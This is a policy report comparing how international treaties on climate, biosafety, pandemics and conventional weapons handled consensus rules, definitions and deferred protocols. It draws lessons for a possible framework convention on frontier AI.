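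### From negotiated targets to national pledges

The parties failed to agree on a successor in Copenhagen. Two years later, in Durban, they adopted a mandate to negotiate an agreement "applicable to all Parties" by 2015, dropping the restriction that had kept developing countries out of the Berlin talks. In Warsaw in 2013, they invited each country to prepare its own contribution before the final conference, so governments arrived in Paris with most of the pledges already written.

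Every five years, each party to the Paris Agreement must submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution. It must take domestic measures towards the pledge but has no legal duty to achieve it. Each new pledge should go further than the last. Parties must report on their progress, and every five years the conference assesses how far the pledges together fall short of the temperature goals.

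American law strongly influenced the design of the Paris Agreement. President Barack Obama intended to join without Senate approval, which would be easier if the agreement contained no binding targets. In the final hours of negotiation, his lawyers found that the draft said developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets. The secretariat changed the word to "should" and announced the change along with corrections of typing errors.

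| Instrument | Talks authorised | Adopted | In force | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convention | December 1990 | May 1992 | March 1994 | 3 years 3 months |
| Kyoto Protocol | April 1995 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 9 years 10 months |
| Kyoto's second period | December 2005 | December 2012 | December 2020 | 15 years |
| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | December 2015 | November 2016 | 4 years 11 months |

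The amendment for Kyoto's second period entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day that period ended. The Paris Agreement entered into force less than eleven months after its adoption. The Kyoto Protocol and its amendment, the two instruments with binding targets, took longest, which suggests that governments moved faster mostly because they asked less of one another. Under a framework convention on AI, negotiators might easily agree that each country will publish its own definition of frontier AI, but those definitions might not match.

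### Country lists that governments could not rewrite

Annex I is nearly the same today as in 1992. The additions were states that had emerged from Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia, along with Liechtenstein, Monaco, Malta and Cyprus. The list still includes Belarus and Ukraine but not Qatar, Singapore, South Korea or China. China produces almost a third of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and more per person than the EU.

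Article 4(2)(f) of the UNFCCC required the parties to consider changes to the lists by the end of 1998, but any change needs "the approval of the Party concerned", and governments have little reason to approve their own move to a group with heavier duties.

Even countries that wanted to change their own listing had trouble doing so. Turkey was in both Annex I and Annex II because it belonged to the OECD, although it was much poorer than most members. It asked to be taken off both lists, stayed out of the convention for years and got off Annex II only in 2001. It is still in Annex I. Kazakhstan asked to join Annex I in 1999 but got that status only under the Kyoto Protocol. In 2011 Russia proposed regular reviews of the lists, but the parties have not adopted the proposal.

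The Paris Agreement avoided this obstacle by referring to "developed" and "developing" countries without listing either, and it calls for a pledge from every party. But the old division survives in climate finance. When the parties set a goal of $300 billion a year in Baku in 2024, richer countries wanted China and the Gulf states to share the obligation, but the decision only encouraged developing countries to contribute voluntarily.

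By contrast, the parties managed to agree on a numerical limit for "dangerous" and tightened it within five years. A definition set early can therefore stay fixed while one left open develops. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because a global temperature goal does not assign costs to any particular country.

The amendment rule also explains much of why the climate convention's country lists froze. The convention named countries and let each one veto its own reclassification. The Montreal Protocol used a consumption threshold for developing countries, so a country could change category without anyone having to amend a list. An AI treaty would avoid the climate convention's problem by placing duties on any country that hosts a model above a set threshold, instead of listing the countries with frontier developers.

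### The voting rule that governments never adopted

Article 7 of the convention requires the parties to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, so any government that opposed voting could block a voting rule.

The draft rules put to the 1995 Berlin conference allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters opposed this, according to The Express Tribune's *How consensus became a veto on climate action* (2026). The parties never settled the dispute and still work under the draft rules, except the one on voting. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher who once worked for the convention's secretariat, calls the episode an "act of sabotage". She also told The Express Tribune that Saudi Arabia kept aviation largely out of the climate talks for two decades.

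Without a voting rule, much depends on who presides. In Cancún in 2010, Patricia Espinosa of Mexico declared the decisions adopted despite Bolivia's objection, arguing that consensus does not give one country a veto. In Doha in 2012, the Qatari president did the same despite Russia's objection. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine responded by holding up part of the next session in Bonn for two weeks, and got "decision-making" onto the conference's agenda.

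Governments failed to agree on that agenda item in Antalya in November 2026 and carried it over to the next conference, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026). Papua New Guinea and Mexico have a separate proposal, dating from 2011, to write a voting rule into the convention. *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026) reports that the parties put this proposal on hold again on the first day in Antalya. The parties can adopt an amendment to the convention by a three-quarters vote if consensus fails, but it binds only the countries that ratify it.

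Countries other than oil exporters can also use the consensus rule to block decisions. The Antalya conference (COP31) was meant to end with a broad political statement, the Antalya Pact. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the pact, which contained no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026) names Panama, Vanuatu, Belize, the Marshall Islands and Norway among the objectors. According to Goodfellow's *The COP We Need #6* (2026), Panama had also threatened to block any decision that did not open a path to majority voting, which would end the single-country veto.

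Governments disagree about the cause of the failure. The EU and its allies blame the absence of wording about fossil fuels. The African Group was prepared to support the texts but blamed rich countries for the texts' weakness on finance. Chatterjee and Kung, writing for the Third World Network, a campaigning organisation, blame EU brinkmanship.

The failure was smaller than the headlines suggested, since the pact was optional and the parties agreed on 36 agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. In Evans's *Experts* (2026), Depledge and Paul Watkinson, a former EU negotiator, both said that Antalya differed from The Hague and Copenhagen, where governments had failed at the main task they had set themselves. However, several of the 36 agreements had little substance, and the parties postponed decisions on cutting emissions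 and on the content of national pledges.

A voting rule might not have helped the EU. About 130 countries, close to two thirds of the convention's 197 members (132), had signed a letter asking the conference to reflect an earlier commitment to move away from fossil fuels. But the COP Observatory points out that far fewer objected to the pact on the floor. Many developing countries were willing to accept the weak pact, so it could conceivably have passed a vote over European objections.

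India, China and the Arab states defend consensus on the grounds that a majority could rewrite obligations or attach new conditions to finance, and that countries are less likely to carry out decisions they opposed. These concerns are reasonable, and they would probably be stronger over AI. The United States and China host most of the leading developers but would have only two votes out of nearly two hundred, so they would be unlikely to join a treaty in which other countries could outvote them on the definition of frontier AI. Drafters would still do better to settle the voting rule in the treaty itself, even if it is a demanding one, because the climate parties have failed for three decades to agree on one afterwards.

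### Did deferral delay the cuts?

In 1992 the world emitted about 22.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement. In 2025 it emitted about 38 billion, nearly 70 per cent more. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which the convention was supposed to stabilise, rose from about 356 parts per million to about 427.

Critics argue that the convention's vague duties helped governments put off cutting emissions while appearing to act. Stoddard, Anderson and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Three Decades of Climate Mitigation* that people emitted more fossil carbon dioxide between 1990 and 2019 (872 billion tonnes) than in the previous 240 years (804 billion). Moderate cuts in the early 1990s could have prevented much of the warming that is now unavoidable. By 2021, rich countries needed cuts of more than 10 per cent a year to meet the Paris goals fairly.

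It is less certain that the form of the treaty was to blame. Stoddard and colleagues, including Depledge, examined nine possible explanations, from climate governance to energy systems and lifestyles. They found that power, including that of the fossil fuel industry and other vested interests, played a part in all nine. Governments under such pressure might well have refused firmer duties in 1992, or accepted and then ignored them. Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto shows that a binding target does little to constrain a government that no longer wants it.

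The argument therefore depends on what governments could have agreed in 1992. The United States, then the largest emitter, would not accept a binding target, so the realistic alternatives were a stronger treaty without it or no treaty. A smaller group might have started cutting emissions earlier than the Kyoto countries did, but its industries would have had to compete with American ones that faced no such limits. A more precise text probably would not have secured an American commitment in 1992. The Berlin Mandate is easier to fault, since it ruled out in advance the only kind of protocol that the Senate said it might accept.

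Defenders of the convention reply that the Paris Agreement would have been impossible without the reporting, science and institutions that the convention built. They are right about reporting. The 1992 text required inventories by "comparable methodologies", and without these nobody could have checked a Kyoto target or compared pledges in Paris. The convention also supplied the secretariat and the annual conferences. It deserves less credit for the science, because governments had set up the IPCC in 1988 and the panel published its first assessment in 1990. It is doubtful that Paris needed 23 years of preparation, because its central device, the national pledge, is simpler than Kyoto's and would have been available from the start.

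Another argument for the vague convention is that nearly every country joined it and stayed, including those that refused its protocols. But the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026 and gave notice on 27 February that it was leaving the convention as well. E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (2026) calls the exit from the convention unprecedented. The United States remains a party until the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026). To return to the Paris Agreement, a future president would first have to rejoin the convention. In 2025, the US government had already missed the deadline for its annual emissions inventory.

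## Biotechnology and pandemic pathogens: treaties that named the later agreement in advance

Two treaties named the agreement that would follow them, unlike the Vienna Convention and the climate convention. The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) of 1992 required its parties to consider a protocol on genetically modified organisms. This led to a protocol in 2000, but several of the largest exporters did not join it. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 with an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens unfinished. Under the agreement's terms, no state can sign it until the annex is ready, so it is still closed for signature.

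### An instruction without a deadline

Article 19(3) of the Convention on Biological Diversity requires the parties to "consider the need for and modalities of" a protocol on the safe transfer, handling and use of living modified organisms that might harm biodiversity. It suggests one procedure for the protocol, advance informed agreement, under which an exporter needs the importing country's consent before the first shipment. The article sets no deadline, and the parties could have complied by considering a protocol and deciding against one.

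The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) does not define "living modified organism", and its definition of "biotechnology" is broad enough to include brewing beer. Governments therefore left the definition of scope to the protocol. This makes the CBD a closer precedent for frontier AI than the ozone convention, whose negotiators already had a list of chemicals in 1985.

The convention entered into force in December 1993, and governments spent almost two more years discussing whether they needed a protocol. In November 1995 the Conference of the Parties set up a working group to draft one. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* recounts that the group's negotiating mandate focused on the movement of modified organisms across borders. Modified organisms grown within a country remained under Article 8(g) of the convention, which sets a general duty to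 manage the risks.

While governments negotiated a protocol, farmers went from planting fewer than 2 million hectares of genetically modified crops in 1996 to about 40 million in 1999, mostly in the United States, Argentina and Canada. By the time governments adopted the protocol, these countries had an export trade to protect.

### The collapse at Cartagena

The working group met six times between July 1996 and February 1999. Governments then gathered in Cartagena, Colombia, to adopt its text, and failed.

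The hardest dispute was over grain. Most developing countries wanted advance consent to apply to all modified organisms, including the maize and soybeans that traders ship in bulk for food and animal feed. Six exporters, known as the Miami Group (Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Uruguay and the United States), wanted to exclude bulk commodities and add a clause protecting their rights under world trade law. On the last night, the other groups were ready to accept a European Union compromise, but the Miami Group refused. The president of the meeting, Colombia's environment minister Juan Mayr, suspended the session.

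Like the parties to the climate convention, the CBD's parties have never agreed on a voting rule for substantive matters, so in practice the protocol needed consensus. The United States had signed the convention but not ratified it, so it had no formal say in the decision, but its five allies were all parties and could block the text on its behalf.

Governments resumed talks in Montreal and adopted the Cartagena Protocol on 29 January 2000. The exporters largely won on grain. A country that approves a modified crop for its own market has to post the decision on a shared website, the Biosafety Clearing-House, within 15 days, and importing countries then apply their own laws. Bulk shipments need only carry a statement that they "may contain" modified organisms. On trade law, the preamble states both that the protocol does not change existing rights and that it is not subordinate to other agreements,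 so lawyers on either side can cite it.

Eleven months later, European shoppers' resistance to modified food was already costing American farmers sales, and exporters had probably begun to prefer common rules to differing import bans. Article 19(3) had not changed, but it had given governments a reason to suspend the session instead of abandoning the subject.

The protocol entered into force on 11 September 2003, after 50 ratifications. None had to come from an exporter, so the Miami Group could not delay it further by not ratifying.

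### What counts as a living modified organism

Article 3 of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* defines a living modified organism as a living organism with "a novel combination of genetic material" obtained through modern biotechnology. It defines a living organism as any biological entity that can transfer or replicate genetic material, expressly including viruses and sterile organisms.

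"Modern biotechnology" means either in vitro work on nucleic acids (DNA or RNA outside an organism), including injecting them directly into cells, or the fusion of cells from different taxonomic families. In either case, the technique must "overcome natural physiological reproductive or recombination barriers" and must not be one that breeders traditionally use.

| Item | Covered? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
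| Maize kernel with an added bacterial gene | Yes | It can germinate, and the gene comes from laboratory work on DNA |
| Flour milled from that maize | No | It is not alive |
| Wheat bred from irradiated seed | No | Radiation is neither of the listed techniques |
| Plant with one gene disabled by editing and no foreign DNA | Disputed | The same change could have arisen naturally |

The definition depends heavily on how someone made the organism. Irradiated wheat may carry thousands of unknown mutations and still fall outside it. A training-compute test for frontier AI has the same weakness. It measures how a developer made a model, and a more efficient method can produce an equally capable model below the threshold.

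The protocol's only full exclusion, in Article 5, is for human medicines that other international agreements or organisations address. The protocol still covers organisms in transit, organisms destined for contained use in a laboratory or similar facility, and bulk grain, but it does not require advance consent for them. Advance consent therefore applies mainly to organisms intended for release into the environment, such as seeds for planting. The importing country has 90 days to acknowledge a notification and 270 days to decide, and its silence does not count as consent.

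### The exporters that stayed out

The United States cannot join the protocol because it is not a party to the CBD. Canada and Argentina signed the protocol but have not ratified it, and Australia did not sign. In 2019 the United States, Argentina and Canada together grew about 57 per cent of the world's genetically modified crops by area. Brazil, the second-largest grower, and Uruguay, a former member of the Miami Group, are parties to the protocol.

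Staying out of the Cartagena Protocol has had little downside. The protocol requires only that trade with non-parties be consistent with its objective, whereas the Montreal Protocol restricts such trade. The Cartagena Protocol still affects American exporters indirectly, because they have to obey the import laws of each country they sell to, and many of those laws follow it. But non-membership helped them in a trade dispute. When the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged Europe's handling of genetically modified crops at the World Trade Organization, the panel decided in 2006 that it did not have to take the protocol into account, because the three complainants were not bound by it.

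### Gene editing and synthetic biology

The negotiators of 2000 had in mind crops with genes from other species. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, which researchers introduced in 2012, can alter a few letters of a plant's own DNA and leave no foreign DNA behind. It is unclear whether the result is a "novel combination", or whether the technique overcomes any natural barrier.

Governments have answered differently, so the same gene-edited plant could be regulated in one party's territory but not in another's. Japan, a party to the protocol, decided in 2019 that an edited organism falls outside its implementing law if no inserted genetic material remains, and in 2021 a Japanese company was selling a gene-edited tomato. The EU's Court of Justice, applying the EU's own definition, ruled in 2018 that the newer editing methods fall under the rules for modified organisms. In December 2025, EU negotiators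 agreed to exempt many edited plants from most of those rules.

In 2014, the CBD's parties set up an expert group on synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms. Global Issues' *Biodiversity Meet Suggests New Guidelines on Synthetic Biology Amid Persisting Questions* (2024) quotes the description the group was to discuss, which called the field "a further development and new dimension of modern biotechnology". That wording uses the protocol's own term but does not settle which products are living modified organisms, and some, such as strands of DNA or enzyme mixtures that work without a cell, are not alive.

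The parties accepted a working definition of this kind in 2016. At the same conference they dissolved a standing expert group on risk assessment, which the campaign group ETC Group (2016) called a move backwards. Since then, governments have argued less about the definition than about who should examine new techniques, and how. According to the Third World Network, the opponents in 2024 of continued "horizon scanning", the regular search for new developments, were largely countries that grow and export modified organisms. A small minority of parties blocked further guidance on assessing risks in October 2025, as Lim (2025) reports for the same organisation in *Discussions on risk assessment of living modified organisms stuck in a loop*.

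A new expert group met in Montreal in May 2026 to identify the benefits and possible harms of synthetic biology, and governments took up the subject in Nairobi that summer. They could not agree on how the draft decision should begin, and the first paragraph of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026) offers "Adopts" and "Takes note" as alternatives in brackets. Target Malaria, which develops modified mosquitoes, published a more favourable account of Nairobi than campaigners did. Its *Synthetic Biology Debates Set the Stage for COP17* emphasises that delegates repeatedly defended case-by-case, science-based assessment.

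Governments adopted decisions on synthetic biology and the risk assessment of modified organisms in Yerevan in October 2026, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). These decisions can guide how governments apply the definition in Article 3, but changing it would require an amendment, which needs ratification. The negotiators of 2000 wrote a precise definition into the protocol but no easy way to update it, whereas parties to the ozone protocol can at least adjust its figures without ratification.

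### The Pandemic Agreement's lock

The dispute behind the unfinished pandemic annex predates COVID-19. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's laboratories because it expected foreign companies to use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Governments settled the dispute for pandemic influenza in a separate framework in 2011, and the Pandemic Agreement is meant to do something similar for other pathogens.

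Article 12 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement creates a system for pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their production of vaccines, medicines and tests available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. The article leaves the terms of this exchange to an annex.

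WHO's members adopted the agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). They cannot sign or ratify it, as they ordinarily could at this point, until they adopt the annex, and 60 states must then ratify it before it enters into force. Until then, the duties that governments have already agreed cannot take effect. Think Global Health notes that these include the first commitments in any international agreement to work towards spreading the manufacture of medical products more widely.

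### What the annex has to define

The annex must define two terms, "pathogens with pandemic potential" and "PABS materials and sequence information", which together decide what the system covers.

The September 2026 draft defined a pathogen with pandemic potential as any pathogen that could keep spreading from person to person and could set off a pandemic emergency. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates still had to consider how to assess the risk, whether to add a list of examples, and whether to exclude influenza viruses. A general test would cover a virus that nobody has seen before, but laboratories would have to judge what a new virus might do. A closed list would be easier to apply, but one written before the COVID-19 pandemic would have missed the virus that caused it. The non-exhaustive list suggested in the draft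 is a compromise, although governments could still disagree about any pathogen not on it.

Frontier AI is similarly hard to define because governments would also be judging a model by harm it might do later, and they have no equivalent of the past pandemics that virologists can study.

The second term matters because a company may no longer need a physical sample to design a vaccine and can use a genetic sequence instead. Scientists often publish sequences in open databases, so a definition limited to physical samples would let manufacturers avoid the obligation. Covering sequences means deciding which databases take part and how to identify their users. Many scientists fear that such conditions would slow research during an outbreak.

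### Where the talks stand

The annex was due at the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, in May 2026. On 1 May the negotiators concluded that they needed more time, and the Assembly gave them until May 2027, with the option of submitting the annex to a special session in 2026 if they finished early.

Governments disagree mainly about contracts. Developing countries want manufacturers to sign binding contracts when they get access to a pathogen (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026, *PABS negotiations extended; legal certainty stressed by developing countries*). The May decision moved somewhat towards this position by adding legally binding contracts with WHO to the negotiators' mandate. Governments still disagree on whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum requirements, with WHO negotiating the rest with each company (Buder, 2026, *PABS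 Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). The second option would defer the terms again, from the annex to individual contracts.

In July the Africa Group and the EU each proposed a model. Both include a laboratory network that WHO would coordinate, recognised databases and binding contracts. They differ on where to keep samples and data, the conditions for sharing them, and when a user starts to owe something in return. Buder found that people close to the talks thought a special session in 2026 unlikely.

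The September round ended without consensus, though delegates told Ramakrishnan that positions were converging and that they saw no reason to rush. But *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (Health Policy Watch, 2026) reports that one of the architects of the original agreement warned against further delay that month. In early November the French diplomat Anne-Claire Amprou, who had co-chaired the talks on the main agreement, joined the leadership of the annex talks. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) calls the annex the "missing" part. Governments ended their latest round on 13 November by recommitting to the May 2027 target, according to *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026).

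Even if they keep to that date, the agreement will have taken two years to open for signature. Ratification will probably take at least another year or two.

### An instruction or a lock

The biotechnology and pandemic negotiators named four later instruments or decisions in total, and three of these had dates. The Cartagena Protocol itself set the dates for bulk shipments and liability, while the Assembly set the date for the annex.

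| Named task | Due | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consider a protocol on modified organisms | No date | Protocol adopted January 2000 |
| Detailed documents for bulk shipments | September 2005 | Agreed March 2006 |
| Rules on liability for damage | 2008, as a target | Adopted October 2010, in force March 2018 |
| Pandemic annex | May 2026 | Now due May 2027 |

Governments missed every deadline, and missing one had no legal penalty. Proposals to list mandatory protocols with deadlines in an AI convention may run into the same problem. Still, governments finished the first three tasks, and naming a task probably helped to keep it on the agenda. The CBD's other main protocol, the Nagoya Protocol on sharing the benefits of genetic resources, is a rough comparison. The 1992 text contained no instruction to consider such a protocol, and governments adopted it in 2010, more than ten years after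 the Cartagena Protocol.

The case for an instruction like Article 19(3) is that a failed protocol negotiation does relatively little damage. When the Cartagena meeting collapsed, the CBD was already in force and its other work continued. If its negotiators had made the whole convention wait for a biosafety protocol, the Miami Group could have held up everything from protected areas to conservation funding to keep grain out of the protocol. The drawback is that governments opposed to a protocol lose nothing by delaying it. They can benefit from the convention's reputation and take part in its meetings for years while their industries grow, as the grain exporters' did.

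Delaying signature until the later agreement is adopted, as the Pandemic Agreement does, protects states that would otherwise lose their bargaining power. If the Pandemic Agreement had opened for signature in 2025, developing countries might have accepted duties to detect and report outbreaks and then waited indefinitely for the vaccines promised in return. The delay also ensures that parliaments know what they are ratifying. A framework convention on AI with the same rule could not enter into force until a protocol had defined "frontier AI".

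But withholding the treaty until its annex is adopted puts pressure only on governments that want the treaty. Even before the first deadline passed, Think Global Health questioned whether countries had much leverage while nothing was in force. A government content without a treaty can let the talks run on, and until the annex is adopted, there is no Conference of the Parties where others could take the subject further. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026 and has no stake in the deadline.

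Holding back a treaty until the later agreement is finished would be riskier for AI than for pandemics. Countries without frontier developers might badly want a treaty, but the United States and China would lose much less without one, and could prolong the talks over a definition while their companies kept releasing models. A treaty that only instructed its parties to negotiate the definition would at least be in force during those talks.

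Neither design specifies what rule applies during the delay, which may matter more than the deadline. The Cartagena Protocol did have an interim rule for bulk grain, the "may contain" statement. It suited exporters, and in 2005 Brazil and New Zealand, both parties to the protocol with large farm exports, blocked the stricter documents due that year. An AI treaty could reverse this incentive with a strict provisional definition, such as a low compute threshold, that would apply until the parties agreed on a better one. Governments with leading developers would then have a reason to finish negotiating, but also a reason to refuse the provisional definition at the outset.

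## Conventional weapons: a framework convention without a protocol on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, is a framework convention with 128 parties. It covers weapons that cause excessive injury or strike soldiers and civilians alike. The main text restricts almost nothing, and the rules are in five protocols, each on one type of weapon or its remains. The parties put autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without human intervention, on their agenda in 2013. The parties still have no protocol on these weapons, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue drafting until 2028 without deciding whether the result will be binding.

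### How states add a protocol

The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Governments adopted the first three with the convention, the laser protocol in 1995, and the one on leftover explosives in 2003. A state has to accept at least two protocols to join, so no government can belong only to the framework. The ozone convention allowed this, and China belonged to it for two years without joining a protocol.

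Any party can propose a protocol on another type of weapon. Usually an expert group open to all parties studies the subject and reports to the annual meeting or the review conference, which takes place about every five years. The parties then decide whether to issue a negotiating mandate. If talks succeed, a conference adopts the protocol, which enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it. Twenty is a low threshold, and the twenty need not include any large military power.

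Adopting a protocol is much harder. The convention does not mention consensus, but Article 8 requires states to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus. The parties now apply that rule at every stage, so a single government can block the experts' report, the mandate or the finished protocol. Presidents of the climate talks have occasionally overruled a lone objector, but CCW diplomats treat consensus as giving every state a veto.

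The veto also applies to procedure. On the first day of the November 2026 review conference, Russia held up proceedings in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and negotiated informally all week to get around the objection.

A serious argument for the CCW's consensus rule is that a ban on a weapon achieves little if the states that have it stay out, and that those states take part in the CCW largely because nobody can outvote them there.

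### Blinding lasers, 1995

Sweden and Switzerland first raised the issue of laser weapons in 1986. Nine years later the parties adopted a protocol that bans using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether blinding is the weapon's only combat function or one of several. It protects the naked eye and the eye behind ordinary glasses, but not the eyes of a soldier looking through binoculars. The protocol defines permanent blindness as an irreversible loss that leaves vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes open. Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet from an object to see what a person with normal sight can see from 200 feet.

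A separate article excludes blinding as a side effect of a lawful use, such as aiming a laser at a tank's sensors. Armies could therefore keep their rangefinders, target markers and anti-sensor lasers, and they gave up only a weapon that few had come close to fielding. The United States opposed a ban until September 1995, when the Pentagon decided it could do without lasers meant to blind. The parties adopted the protocol the following month.

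The protocol had 111 parties by May 2026, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Diplomats often cite the protocol as a ban that came before the weapon. It suggests that negotiators can settle a definition quickly once the main opponent has decided what it is willing to give up. The test of design would be of little use in defining frontier AI, because developers don't build general-purpose models for a single function.

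### Cluster munitions, 2011

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In 2006, the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway then started separate talks, which produced a treaty in 2008. The CCW's parties also took up the subject and had a draft protocol by November 2011.

The draft banned cluster munitions made before 1980. States could keep newer ones that met a technical standard, such as having a self-destruct mechanism, and could take up to twelve years to give up those that did not. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, which held most of the world's stockpile, supported the draft or were prepared to accept it. About fifty other states rejected it. Most of them had already accepted the 2008 ban, and they feared that a weaker treaty would make the weapons respectable again.

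In this case the consensus rule worked against the military powers and protected the stricter standard. But the United States said the draft would have immediately outlawed more than two million of its munitions, and once the draft failed, the country had no legal duty to give up any of them.

### Autonomous weapons: ten years without a definition

In November 2013 the CCW's parties authorised an informal meeting of experts "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in lethal autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met each year from 2014 to 2016, and the parties then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since.

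Governments came to the talks with very different ideas of what an autonomous weapon is.

| Source | Test | Reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US directive, 2012 | Once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention | Includes some missile defences already in service |
| British doctrine, 2017 | Understands higher-level intent and direction | No existing weapon |
| Chinese paper, 2018 | Lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn | Almost no existing weapon |
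| International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) | Selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention | Broad, and not limited to lethal weapons |

In 2018, China called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. The ban would have required China to give up little, although it sounded like a major concession, because the weapons China's definition covered would strike indiscriminately and so were already unlawful.

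After the 2018 annual meeting, the Future of Life Institute (2018), which campaigns for controls on AI, complained that the talks on autonomous weapons would continue with no clear objective and less time than before. In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles. These confirm that international humanitarian law, the law on how armies may fight, applies to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for using them because responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The principles do not define autonomous weapons.

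*Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (Klare, 2022) reports that the December 2021 review conference ended without agreement on binding controls, eight years into the discussions. The parties told the experts to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022).

In 2023, fourteen states, most of them Latin American, proposed a complete draft protocol. The draft is in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, an archive run by disarmament campaigners. The parties did not use it as the basis for negotiation. That November they asked the experts for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a voluntary code, so the parties had now left open its legal force as well as the definition and the duties.

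### A working description in 2026

The experts' draft of December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The agreement was provisional, on the understanding that no part of the draft had consensus until the whole draft did.

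At the experts' session in March 2026, the number of states prepared to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 in a week, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 CCW parties among them.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, the report keeps the core of the December description, adds that the system can cause death, and excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and timing.

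That exclusion matters for a kind of drone already in use. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine sent 117 drones against Russian airbases. People chose the targets, but a drone that had locked on could finish the strike by itself if it lost contact with its operator, as Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* describes. The September description would probably exclude those drones, but it would cover the same aircraft if its software could look for another bomber after finding the first one gone. An inspector examining the drone on the ground might not be able to tell which software it was running.

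The report also lists ways to comply with existing law. Commanders should limit the types of target, the duration of an operation and the area it covers, and should be able to switch a weapon off where feasible. But Human Rights Watch (2026) called the report "significantly watered down", and the ICRC found that it mostly restated general principles. A ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had wide support in the group, but the final version does not include it. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that, before the session ended, diplomats already doubted that the talks would achieve anything because of American and Russian opposition.

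### The review conference of November 2026

On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by majority vote, called on the CCW's parties to proceed to negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November with several proposals for the experts' next mandate, which 日本時事新聞 compares with the final decision.

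| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
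| Decision adopted | Instrument of undecided nature | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

Most governments favoured a protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the majority lost. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his reading of motives needs some caution, but he records the changes of wording almost hour by hour. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

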